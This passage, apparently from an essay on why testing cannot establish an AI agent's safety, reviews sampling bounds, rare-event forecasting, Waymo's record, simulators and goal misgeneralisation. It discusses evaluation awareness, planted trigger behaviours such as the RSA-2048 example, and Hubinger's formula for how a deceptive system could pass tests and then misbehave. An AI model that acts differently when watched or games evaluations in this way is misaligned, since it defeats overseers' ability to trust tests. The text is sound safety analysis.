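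The tester with 900 cats used a sample that was 10% dogs, but the real share is 42.9%, so the distance is 0.329. The bound allows the real error rate to be up to 32.9 percentage points above the measured one. The actual gap is only 3.3 points, because the classifier is only slightly worse at dogs than at cats. If it got every cat right and every dog wrong, the gap would be 32.9 points.

If a tester sees no failures in n tests, and d is the distance between the test mix and the real one, the most the tester can conclude with 95% confidence is that

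*failure rate in use ≤ 3/n + d*

With a million tests and a distance of 1%, the limit is 0.0003% + 1%. A billion tests would leave it at about 1%.

The tester can't look up d for the purchasing agent the way anyone can look up how many cats and dogs there are in Germany. To find d, the tester would have to compare next year's orders with the test orders in every respect that could matter, and according to premise 4, nobody has a complete list of those respects. The distance may well be small, but the tester can't put a number on it. With sampling, the tester therefore no longer has to list the agent's future situations, but still has to know that they will resemble the tests.

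The obvious way to keep tests close to real use is to draw them from it. In OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, an unreleased model responds to requests from past ChatGPT traffic, and researchers count how often it shows any of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tried the method on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing any data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 comparisons, and more accurate than tests with deliberately challenging prompts in all 4 comparisons.

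This is good evidence that sampling works for a general-purpose chatbot, at least over a few months and for behaviours that researchers know how to count. But the requests come from people who were using an older model. If the new model can do something the old one couldn't, people will start asking for it, and the old traffic will contain few such requests. Outsiders also can't see the traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations could be used instead, which would add another source of error because public conversations differ from private ones.

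### Cases of a new kind

Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next case will be of a kind they haven't seen before. Suppose the company sorts 10,000 past orders into kinds and finds that 50 of them were the only order of their kind. Under the *Good–Turing estimate*, the chance that the next order will be of a new kind is about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

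If we set aside one of the 10,000 orders at random, the chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 9,999 is 50 in 10,000, because 50 of the orders are each the only one of their kind. The order set aside is like a next order arriving after 9,999 others, so the chance that the real next order is of a new kind should be about the same.

This is a clever answer to premise 4. If the agent handles 200 orders a day, the company can learn to expect about one new kind of order a day without knowing what the missing kinds are, or even how many there are. It can also watch the estimate fall as the agent handles more orders. If 5% of the agent's orders are still of new kinds, the company has a good reason to keep a person involved.

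The estimate depends on how people sort the orders into kinds. If a kind is "an invoice from a known supplier that matches the order", the invoice with a changed account number is the same kind as thousands of ordinary ones and never counts as new. If a kind also includes the exact amount and the date, nearly every order is the only one of its kind, and the estimate approaches 100%. Two orders should count as the same kind when they call for the same action and the agent treats them alike, which is the uniformity hypothesis again. The estimate also measures only how often new kinds appear, not how much harm they could do.

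The reasoning fails more badly when the source of the cases changes, because it treats the next order as if it could have been any of the orders so far. A port strike, new suppliers or a change of policy can bring hundreds of orders of a new kind in one day. New users may ask for things the old ones never did, and an update to the agent changes the replies it gets. If the company also lets the agent hire contractors, the 0.5% doesn't measure how often contracts will bring surprises, because none of the 10,000 old orders involved contractors.

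Sheahan (2026) accepts in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some "unknown unknowns" appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. OpenAI therefore also looks for new failures after release, using reasoning models to examine how users react to the model's answers. This method should more easily find failures that annoy or confuse users than failures they never notice.

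### Forecasting the worst of a billion requests

A system that does very well in tests can still fail many times if it handles enough requests. A million tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to three in a million, which would mean 30,000 failures in ten billion requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent at this scale.

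*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to get more information out of each test. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so every request has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the answer the tester saw was harmless. The paper calls this the *elicitation probability*. Testers can use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of requests to estimate how quickly the risk rises as the sample grows.

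For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand (10⁻³) chance. Increasing the number of requests tenfold has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a chance of 10⁻¹·⁵, about 3%, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a chance of 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵, about 18%. A tester could therefore predict a serious risk of harm at 100,000 requests even if all 1,000 test answers were harmless.

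Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They assume that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the upper end of many distributions behaves this way. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

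Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests designed to extract harmful information on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely four versions of Anthropic's Claude were to give one specific harmful answer to each request. Using 100 to 1,000 of the requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

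Results were better for multiple-choice questions about whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The requests varied in their instructions about what sort of assistant to be. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

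In the experiments, the forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test set. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could extend further, but checking one for billions of requests would require running billions of requests. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, and say they did not study what happens when the two differ. In real use they can differ, because attackers change their requests in response to the model and users find new uses for it.

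The method can fail even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same collection. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) drew both from a collection of real user prompts labelled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One reason they give for such errors is that a small test set may miss a rare kind of prompt that a larger set contains. The straight line then describes only the common kinds. If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common prompts can predict the latter.

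Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. The method is promising for risks that developers already know how to provoke. But the training set presumably has to include the rare kinds of input, or something like them, so developers still have to think of those kinds first.

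*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts on 7,725 harmful requests, made up of 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each. It used a random 30% of the requests to predict the other 70%. Nearly all the questions must therefore have had paraphrases in both groups, so the forecasts were hardly tested on new kinds of request.

Other researchers are finding ways to measure the probabilities used in such forecasts with less computation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers, repeatedly shift computation towards those that seem most likely to turn harmful, and then correct the estimate for this bias. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its estimates as inputs to the method of Jones and colleagues. Such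 work improves the estimate for each request without making the sample of requests more representative.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is very close to the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated ten years earlier, when the Google project that became Waymo had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

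Waymo compares its crashes with those of average human drivers in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. By my arithmetic, Waymo's cars had about 3 of these serious crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The crash reports are public, so outsiders can check the results.

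This is strong evidence that people can gather useful statistics in an open world. Waymo's engineers never listed everything that can happen on a street in Los Angeles. Its cars encountered situations there in their natural proportions, including many that nobody would have thought to list.

The record is not yet long enough to settle the question about deaths. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of their threshold. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately.

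The averages also combine different systems and leave out some conditions. Waymo pools all its software releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A good overall average also doesn't guarantee a good result in each city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers overall, but a higher rate than for human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a longer period and a different kind of crash, so both results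 can be right.

Crash rates also leave out harms that aren't crashes. The record covers the period of the San Francisco power cut, but an ambulance stuck behind a stationary robotaxi doesn't count as a crash, even if the delay harms the patient.

Waymo says it uses evidence other than its crash record to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, then uses the crash data to check whether that decision was sound. The 271 million miles therefore don't refute step 5 of the argument, which is about what anyone can check before a system goes into use. They do show that a company can release a system cautiously and then learn a lot about it.

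### Keeping a record for a general agent

A mile of city driving is a fairly uniform unit, a crash is easy to recognise, and human drivers on the same streets provide a baseline. The purchasing agent's company could similarly count orders, decide what loss counts as a failure and compare the agent with the company's human buyers, though some bad orders would take months to discover.

An agent with no fixed task has no natural unit like the mile. An hour of booking hotels and an hour of running a chemistry laboratory expose people to very different risks, and an average over both depends on how much of each the agent did. Suppose it has completed a million tasks without serious harm, of which 1,000 were laboratory work. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of three in a million on its overall rate of serious harm, for that mix of tasks. For laboratory work alone, the upper limit is three in 1,000.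 If customers start using the agent mainly in laboratories, the first figure no longer applies. For a task it has never done, n is zero and the rule gives no limit.

Developers can argue that experience with one task carries over to another. If an agent has never ignored a spending limit in a million varied tasks, it would be surprising for it to ignore one the first time it ordered laboratory supplies. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about why the agent obeyed the limits, and the number of tasks doesn't establish the reason.

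The company can also expand in stages, as Waymo did, giving the agent one new kind of task at a time under tight limits and loosening the limits as its track record grows. Each stage then produces evidence from the right distribution, at least until the world or the agent changes. This method can't be used where the first failure would be a catastrophe, which was Smith's worry about missile defence.

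## Can a simulated world stand in for the real one?

If an agent's first failure could be a catastrophe, its developers would want that failure to happen somewhere harmless. Airlines have pilots practise engine fires in flight simulators for the same reason. In a simulated world, the purchasing agent could face a thousand port strikes in an afternoon, so its developers wouldn't have to wait ten years for one. Its actions would affect what happened next, which they can't do in a recording. If it paid a fraudster, nobody would lose money.

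Simulation therefore seems to answer both premise 3 and premise 4. The agent's actions shape what it meets next, and nobody has to list the situations in advance as long as the simulator can produce them. How well this works depends on where the simulator gets its situations.

### How developers build a simulated test

The simplest kind of test follows a script. The developers set up an inbox, write the invoices and emails beforehand, and check at the end which invoices the agent paid. This test is easy to repeat and score. But the simulated suppliers can only send replies written in advance, so they can't answer a question the developers didn't expect.

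Developers can fill this gap by having a second language model play the other people. In τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, each task has a database of flights or shop orders, a set of company policies, and an instruction that describes what a customer wants. A language model reads the instruction and plays the customer. The agent talks to this customer and uses software tools to look up and change records. A program then compares the final database with the expected one and gives the agent a score of 1 or 0.

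A language model can also simulate the tools that another model uses. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* examines how a new model would handle coding work that employees had given to an older one. Recreating every outside system as it had been was often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have caused the harms the researchers were trying to predict. They instead had another model simulate the tools' responses. To keep those responses realistic, they let it consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

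*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank routinely tests changes to its customer-service agents in simulated conversations. A batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes, and these tests have revealed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank still bases deployment decisions on results with real customers. This seems sensible, because failing in simulation is a much stronger reason to fix a change than passing is to release it.

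### Customers who are too easy to please

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how an agent's success rate changes when a language model plays the customer instead of a person. The same agent attempted the same 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 recruited people and with 31 language models in that role. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

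The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. A person might open by saying only that they need help with a return, whereas a simulated customer often gives a name, an email address, an order number and a date at once. Only 1% of the messages from one model, GPT-4o, were short, compared with 29% of the messages from people, and about 49% were polite, compared with 15%. The agent therefore had less practice with the missing information and impatience that make customer service difficult.

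Developers can't correct for simulator error by always subtracting 14 percentage points, because not every simulator overstates the agent's success rate. Four models that other researchers had specially trained to imitate users gave lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following complicated instructions. They also found that more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series. In a small experiment, they used their findings to write instructions meant to make one model behave more like a person. Some of its habits improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

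The automatic score was also unreliable. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a score of 0 to be successful, and a third of those with a score of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. In terms of the thermostat example, the test measured performance against a specification that nobody had properly validated.

The people in this study were also acting, so real customers with their own money at stake might differ from the simulated ones even more. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise concludes that simulated users give a wrong picture of how agents perform with real users, and adds that simulated users hide differences between demographic groups.

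### What the builders leave out

Zhou and colleagues could find that the simulated customers were too polite because they knew to compare them with people. It is harder to notice something that is missing entirely. A simulator is a world model that someone runs to get examples, so it has the gap between model and world that Smith described. If the designers of the Thule radar had built a simulator in 1960, they would most likely have left out the moon.

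Using a language model as the simulator helps somewhat, because it may produce situations nobody on the team had thought of, but the team still can't tell which kinds of situation the simulation leaves out.

A simulation can also be inaccurate because of details its builders control. One of the failures OpenAI tried to predict was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

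To find out why their largest forecasts had missed, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the simulated environment on requests from its real traffic. Because the requests were real, any remaining difference from the real failure rates had to come from the environment, which accounted for most of the large errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model in the test and the software that ran it for customers, and they have since corrected that difference.

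The forecasts were still good at separating common failures from rare ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual failure rates on a logarithmic scale across 60 comparisons. For GPT-5.4, though, they beat a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories. OpenAI was also simulating its own software, whereas the purchasing agent's developers would have to simulate suppliers, banks and courts.

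### The factors of RSA-2048

Some inputs can't appear in any test, however good the simulator. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger discusses an example that he credits to his colleague Paul Christiano. It concerns *adversarial training*, in which developers use one system to search for inputs that make another misbehave, then train the second not to misbehave on them.

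RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public mathematical challenge. It is the product of two prime numbers, but nobody knows which two. The largest number of this kind that anyone has factored has 250 digits, and factoring it took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. Factoring RSA-2048 by the same method would take very roughly a hundred billion times as much work. But a computer can check a proposed answer in almost no time, because it only has to multiply two numbers.

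Suppose that a system behaves well unless its input contains two numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048, in which case it does something terrible. Neither a tester nor a simulator can trigger this behaviour without first factoring RSA-2048, even if the tester has read the code and understands exactly what the system will do. The system therefore passes every test that anyone can run. If somebody publishes the factors years later, every copy that receives them as input will misbehave.

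The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to recognise than to bring about. The date, which Hubinger also mentions, is one example. A tester can set a computer's clock to next year, but can't fill the simulated web with next year's actual news. Ordinary agents also receive inputs that are hard to fake, such as a bank's digital signature, which is easy to check and practically impossible to forge. A tester who wants to know how the purchasing agent treats a message the bank has really signed therefore needs the bank's help.

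This example shows a limit of testing that doesn't depend on premise 4. The dangerous input has a short and exact description, but testers can't produce it. So even if people could describe every situation an agent will meet, passing every test they could run would not prove that the agent is safe.

The thought experiment doesn't show that any real system behaves this way. Hubinger is worried about a *deceptive* system, one that behaves well during training so that it can pursue different aims later. Such a system would have a motive to wait for a sign that no tester could fake. An honest system might also fail on an input that no tester could produce, but only by accident.

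Christiano proposes letting the tester describe the dangerous input without producing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a *pseudo-input*. Someone then has to work out what the system would do on an input that fits the description. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores the related idea of estimating the probability of a rare failure without finding any input that causes it. Both approaches require a way to reason about what happens inside the system, because neither produces a dangerous input to run it on.

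### Agents that recognise a test

A capable agent may be able to tell a test from real use even without a secret number. The simulated company might have a suspiciously tidy database, or a customer who is never annoyed. Researchers call the ability to notice such things *evaluation awareness*. In an early example from 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote during a test that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to see if it was paying attention.

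Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). They scored the models by *AUROC*, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best overall score was 0.83, rising to 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

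Li and colleagues at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. They noticed that a question that works well for one model can work badly for another, so they chose up to five questions separately for each model. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The 0.89 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.83 because the transcripts were different.

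The models were probably responding to more than signs of a test. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real conversations depended on which model had written the replies. Every judge rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use. A model can therefore score well or badly partly because of its writing style.

These experiments measure what a model can do when someone asks it directly. During a real test, nobody asks, and the question may never come up in the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit on awareness, assuming the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

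Developers often look for spontaneous awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) explains why this is becoming unreliable. It cites UK AI Security Institute figures from an Anthropic system card, the report a developer releases with a new model. When the institute asked the models after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it might be being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Judged by its reasoning alone, the newer model would have seemed less aware.

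Donnelly and colleagues studied whether researchers could detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested from the numbers inside its network. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then used the symbol to check the results of three families of methods for reading a model's internal state, without giving the methods any information about what the symbol meant. None of the methods consistently did better than chance, even though this model relied on fairly obvious signs of a test.

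### Does recognising a test change what an agent does?

A model's ability to recognise tests should worry developers only if it changes how the model behaves. The evidence that it does is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to express awareness of being tested. In some scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving, the altered model was more likely to misbehave. This suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, although such an alteration may also affect other parts of the model's behaviour.

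Donnelly and colleagues summarise several other experiments. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem found effects that differed between models in size and direction. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

A model that recognizes a test could also behave worse in it than in real use. For example, an agent that can tell it is in a simulation might delete a customer's records because no real person will suffer. Developers therefore can't correct for the problem by assuming that every agent is somewhat more dangerous than it looks. They would have to measure the effect for each agent, and the experiments so far don't provide a reliable way to do that when the agent doesn't mention that it recognizes the test.

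### Making the test look like the job

The best reply is to remove the signs that reveal a test. Testers can do this by drawing their cases from real use, and OpenAI's work is good evidence that this helps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an experiment in which GPT-5.2 was shown transcripts of its own behaviour. The model classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. For simulated conversations based on real requests, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

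The researchers also measured how often the model wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests, depending on the group. The rate in simulated conversations was again much closer to the rate in real ones.

They also had some success simulating tools, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same work and had to pick the real one. When the model simulating the tools had no extra help, the judge chose the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and the other aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

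This result is impressive, but the setting was favourable because OpenAI had the complete code for each task. The researchers had also improved the simulator over eight rounds against a judge of this kind. A more capable model might notice something GPT-5.4 missed. Nobody has shown the same for an agent that spends weeks negotiating with strangers.

Even a test that nobody could distinguish from real use would not fully solve the problem of a deceptive system. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger considers a system that wants to misbehave at least once after release but can't tell when testing has ended. Its best option is to gamble. If it behaves well with probability p on each case, and there are n test cases followed by m real ones, it gets its way with probability

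*pⁿ × (1 − pᵐ)*

The first factor is the chance of passing all the tests, and the second is the chance of misbehaving at least once afterwards. The product is largest when pᵐ = n/(n + m). A system that follows this strategy and passes the tests will then misbehave in use with probability

*m/(n + m)*

If there are nine times as many tests as real cases, real cases make up 10% of the total. If there are a million tests and ten billion real cases, they make up 99.99%. The system would still misbehave only about nine times in those ten billion cases. That would be an excellent record if the misbehaviour were a rude reply, but not if it were a catastrophe.

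### When a test reaches the outside world

Failure in a simulation is safe only if nothing the agent does there affects anyone outside. This requirement conflicts with realism, because the easiest way to make a simulated website or bank convincing is to connect the agent to a real one. Nubank's tests avoid the problem by returning invented responses whenever the agent calls a tool that could change a record. OpenAI's researchers gave the model that simulated the tools read-only access to network services, so it could look things up but not change them.

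The boundary between a test environment and the real world can fail. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that evaluations meant to be isolated had reached real organisations. The same year, agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Specialists in testing AI were responsible for these evaluations, but outsiders were still exposed to failures that the tests should have contained.

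The boundary around a test environment has its own specification, which is that nothing the agent does inside affects anything outside. To verify this, developers have to know every connection between the environment and the rest of the world, and allow for anything the agent might do with them. This is a much smaller task than describing the open world. A computer with no network connection has few other links to the outside, and engineers can inspect them. But each connection they add to make the test more realistic gives them more to check.

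Developers can run the most dangerous tests on isolated machines and accept that the agent may recognise them as tests. They can give the agent more realistic surroundings when a containment failure would do little damage. But then they test the abilities that matter most under the least realistic conditions. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's objection to beta-testing a superintelligence also applies to a simulation if the agent might escape it.

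## Can one check what the agent is trying to do instead?

If developers have to test an agent's most dangerous abilities under the least realistic conditions, they have good reason to look for evidence beyond test results. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose verifying what the system is trying to do. They suggest that inspecting an AI's "cognitive design" might show that it was looking for ethical solutions, even if nobody could predict which solution it would find. For example, if the purchasing agent's developers knew that it was honestly trying to get the factory its parts at a fair price, they might trust it in a port strike that no test had covered.

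### How an aim could cover every situation

The proposal is attractive for the same reason as the proof about the sorting program, which covered every possible list because one statement stayed true at every step. If an agent keeps a harmless aim in every situation and pursues it well, nobody has to check each situation separately. Similarly, people could be confident that Deep Blue would tend to win even though they couldn't predict its moves.

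Checking what the agent is trying to do also means that the developers don't have to foresee every situation it will face. To write a test for a port strike, they must think of port strikes months ahead, along with everything else that could go wrong. The agent only has to deal with the strike it is reading about in today's news. The developers could therefore have good grounds for trusting the agent even if Premise 4 is true.

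Checking what the agent is trying to do works only if someone can find out its aim, and if that aim stays the same in new settings and as the agent learns. The agent must also be competent enough to pursue the aim without causing harm by accident. For example, an honest agent that can't recognise a forged invoice will still pay the fraudster.

Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written it into the program, which scored positions and searched for moves that led to good ones. Deep Blue still lost one of the six games in its 1997 match against Kasparov. A system that tends to succeed can fail occasionally, which matters little in chess but could matter a great deal when a failure can cause a catastrophe.

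A modern agent's aim comes from training and is not written into its code in this way. Developers choose a reward, which scores the agent's performance, and training adjusts the network's parameters until the agent scores well. The agent may end up pursuing what the developers wanted, or something else that happened to coincide with it during training.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second outcome. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

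The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. In an ordinary failure of ability, the agent gets stuck or dies. The reward was correct, so the developers could not have found the problem by checking the reward.

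The goals "move right" and "go to the wall" would both explain what the agent did. To tell them apart, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The part that chooses actions had learned one wrong goal and the critic had learned another. An auditor who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and so would have predicted its behavior incorrectly.

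More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving any reward there. But the researchers either knew to vary the coin's position or had access to the new levels. The purchasing agent's developers would have to know which regular features of its training might later change.

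The right goal can also be unclear to people. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape, so people would have to decide which one the task was about before they could call either choice wrong.

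Langosco and colleagues also suggest a way to identify goals from behaviour. For a recorded run τ, they compare two explanations: that the agent was pursuing some goal R, and that it was following a rule with no goal. The probability of the run under the first explanation is

*p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)*

Here η(R) is how likely each goal seemed beforehand, and the sum is over all the goals considered. If this probability is higher than the corresponding one for rules without goals, and the agent gets little reward, the run counts as goal misgeneralisation. The method worked in a small grid where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that got stuck.

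They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that η is hard to choose. The developers of the purchasing agent would also need a list of the goals it might have learned, and they would be no better at completing that list than at listing the situations it might meet.

### Language models with planted behaviours

CoinRun agents are tiny by current standards, but the same ambiguity can arise in language models. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states it formally. Two hypotheses about a system's aims, θ and θ′, are indistinguishable under a set of tests if

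*P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every possible set of results D*

If two systems give the same test results, no rule for interpreting those results can tell them apart, even if the systems would behave very differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro proves that, under certain assumptions, this happens when a system's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. A passing result then shows only that the system belongs to a group that behaves well under test conditions.

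Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to show that such a system can exist. It complied perfectly when prompts contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but behaved differently when equivalent prompts had no such signs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. One of the resulting models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else.

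These models show that a language model can learn a condition that most testers would never think to try, but researchers made them on purpose, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces something similar. Santos-Grueiro emphasises that tests remain useful for finding violations. A single bad result can show that a system doesn't always behave well.

### Arvan's argument and the problem of induction

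Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks no amount of research can fill this gap. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he summarises an argument from his paper in the journal *AI & Society*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People can place a language model in an unlimited number of situations, so there is no limit to the number of functions it might have learned.
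2. Researchers can only collect evidence from a tiny share of those situations. No test has shown how a language model behaves when it really has power over humanity, for example.
3. Whatever the evidence, some harmless functions and some harmful ones fit it equally well.
4. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a model has learned a harmful interpretation of its goals until it misbehaves.

Arvan compares two functions. Under one, a model always tells people the truth. Under the other, it tells the truth only until it gains power over humanity, at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies to get what it wants. Both functions fit the same data up to that moment. The date has passed, but the example works just as well with a later one.

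He describes the number of possible prompts as uncountable, although a language model's input space is finite. This doesn't affect his argument, which requires only two functions that agree in every test but differ somewhere important.

The obvious reply is that the same argument applies to everything people learn from experience. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) discusses an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and when someone asks you for 68 plus 57, you say 125. A sceptic points out that your past sums fit addition, but also fit a rule that matches addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 here. Nothing in those sums shows which rule you meant by "plus". Yet people trust each other's arithmetic, as well as medicines and bridges, on finite evidence. If Arvan's argument rules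 out reliable knowledge of language models, it seems to rule out nearly all knowledge of the future.

This is a good reply to his claim that tests can *never* reliably support predictions, but it doesn't show that we should be as confident about an AI as about a bridge. Bayes' rule explains why. For a harmless function A and a harmful function B,

*P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]*

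If both functions predict the same test results, the last ratio is 1 and the tests don't change the odds. The odds then depend only on how plausible each function was before the tests. A rule that switches to 5 at an arbitrary number is implausible because nothing in a person's education would produce it. But training rewards an agent for behaviour that its developers can observe, so it could plausibly learn the rule "behave well when observed". CoinRun is a small example in which training favoured the wrong one of two simple rules.

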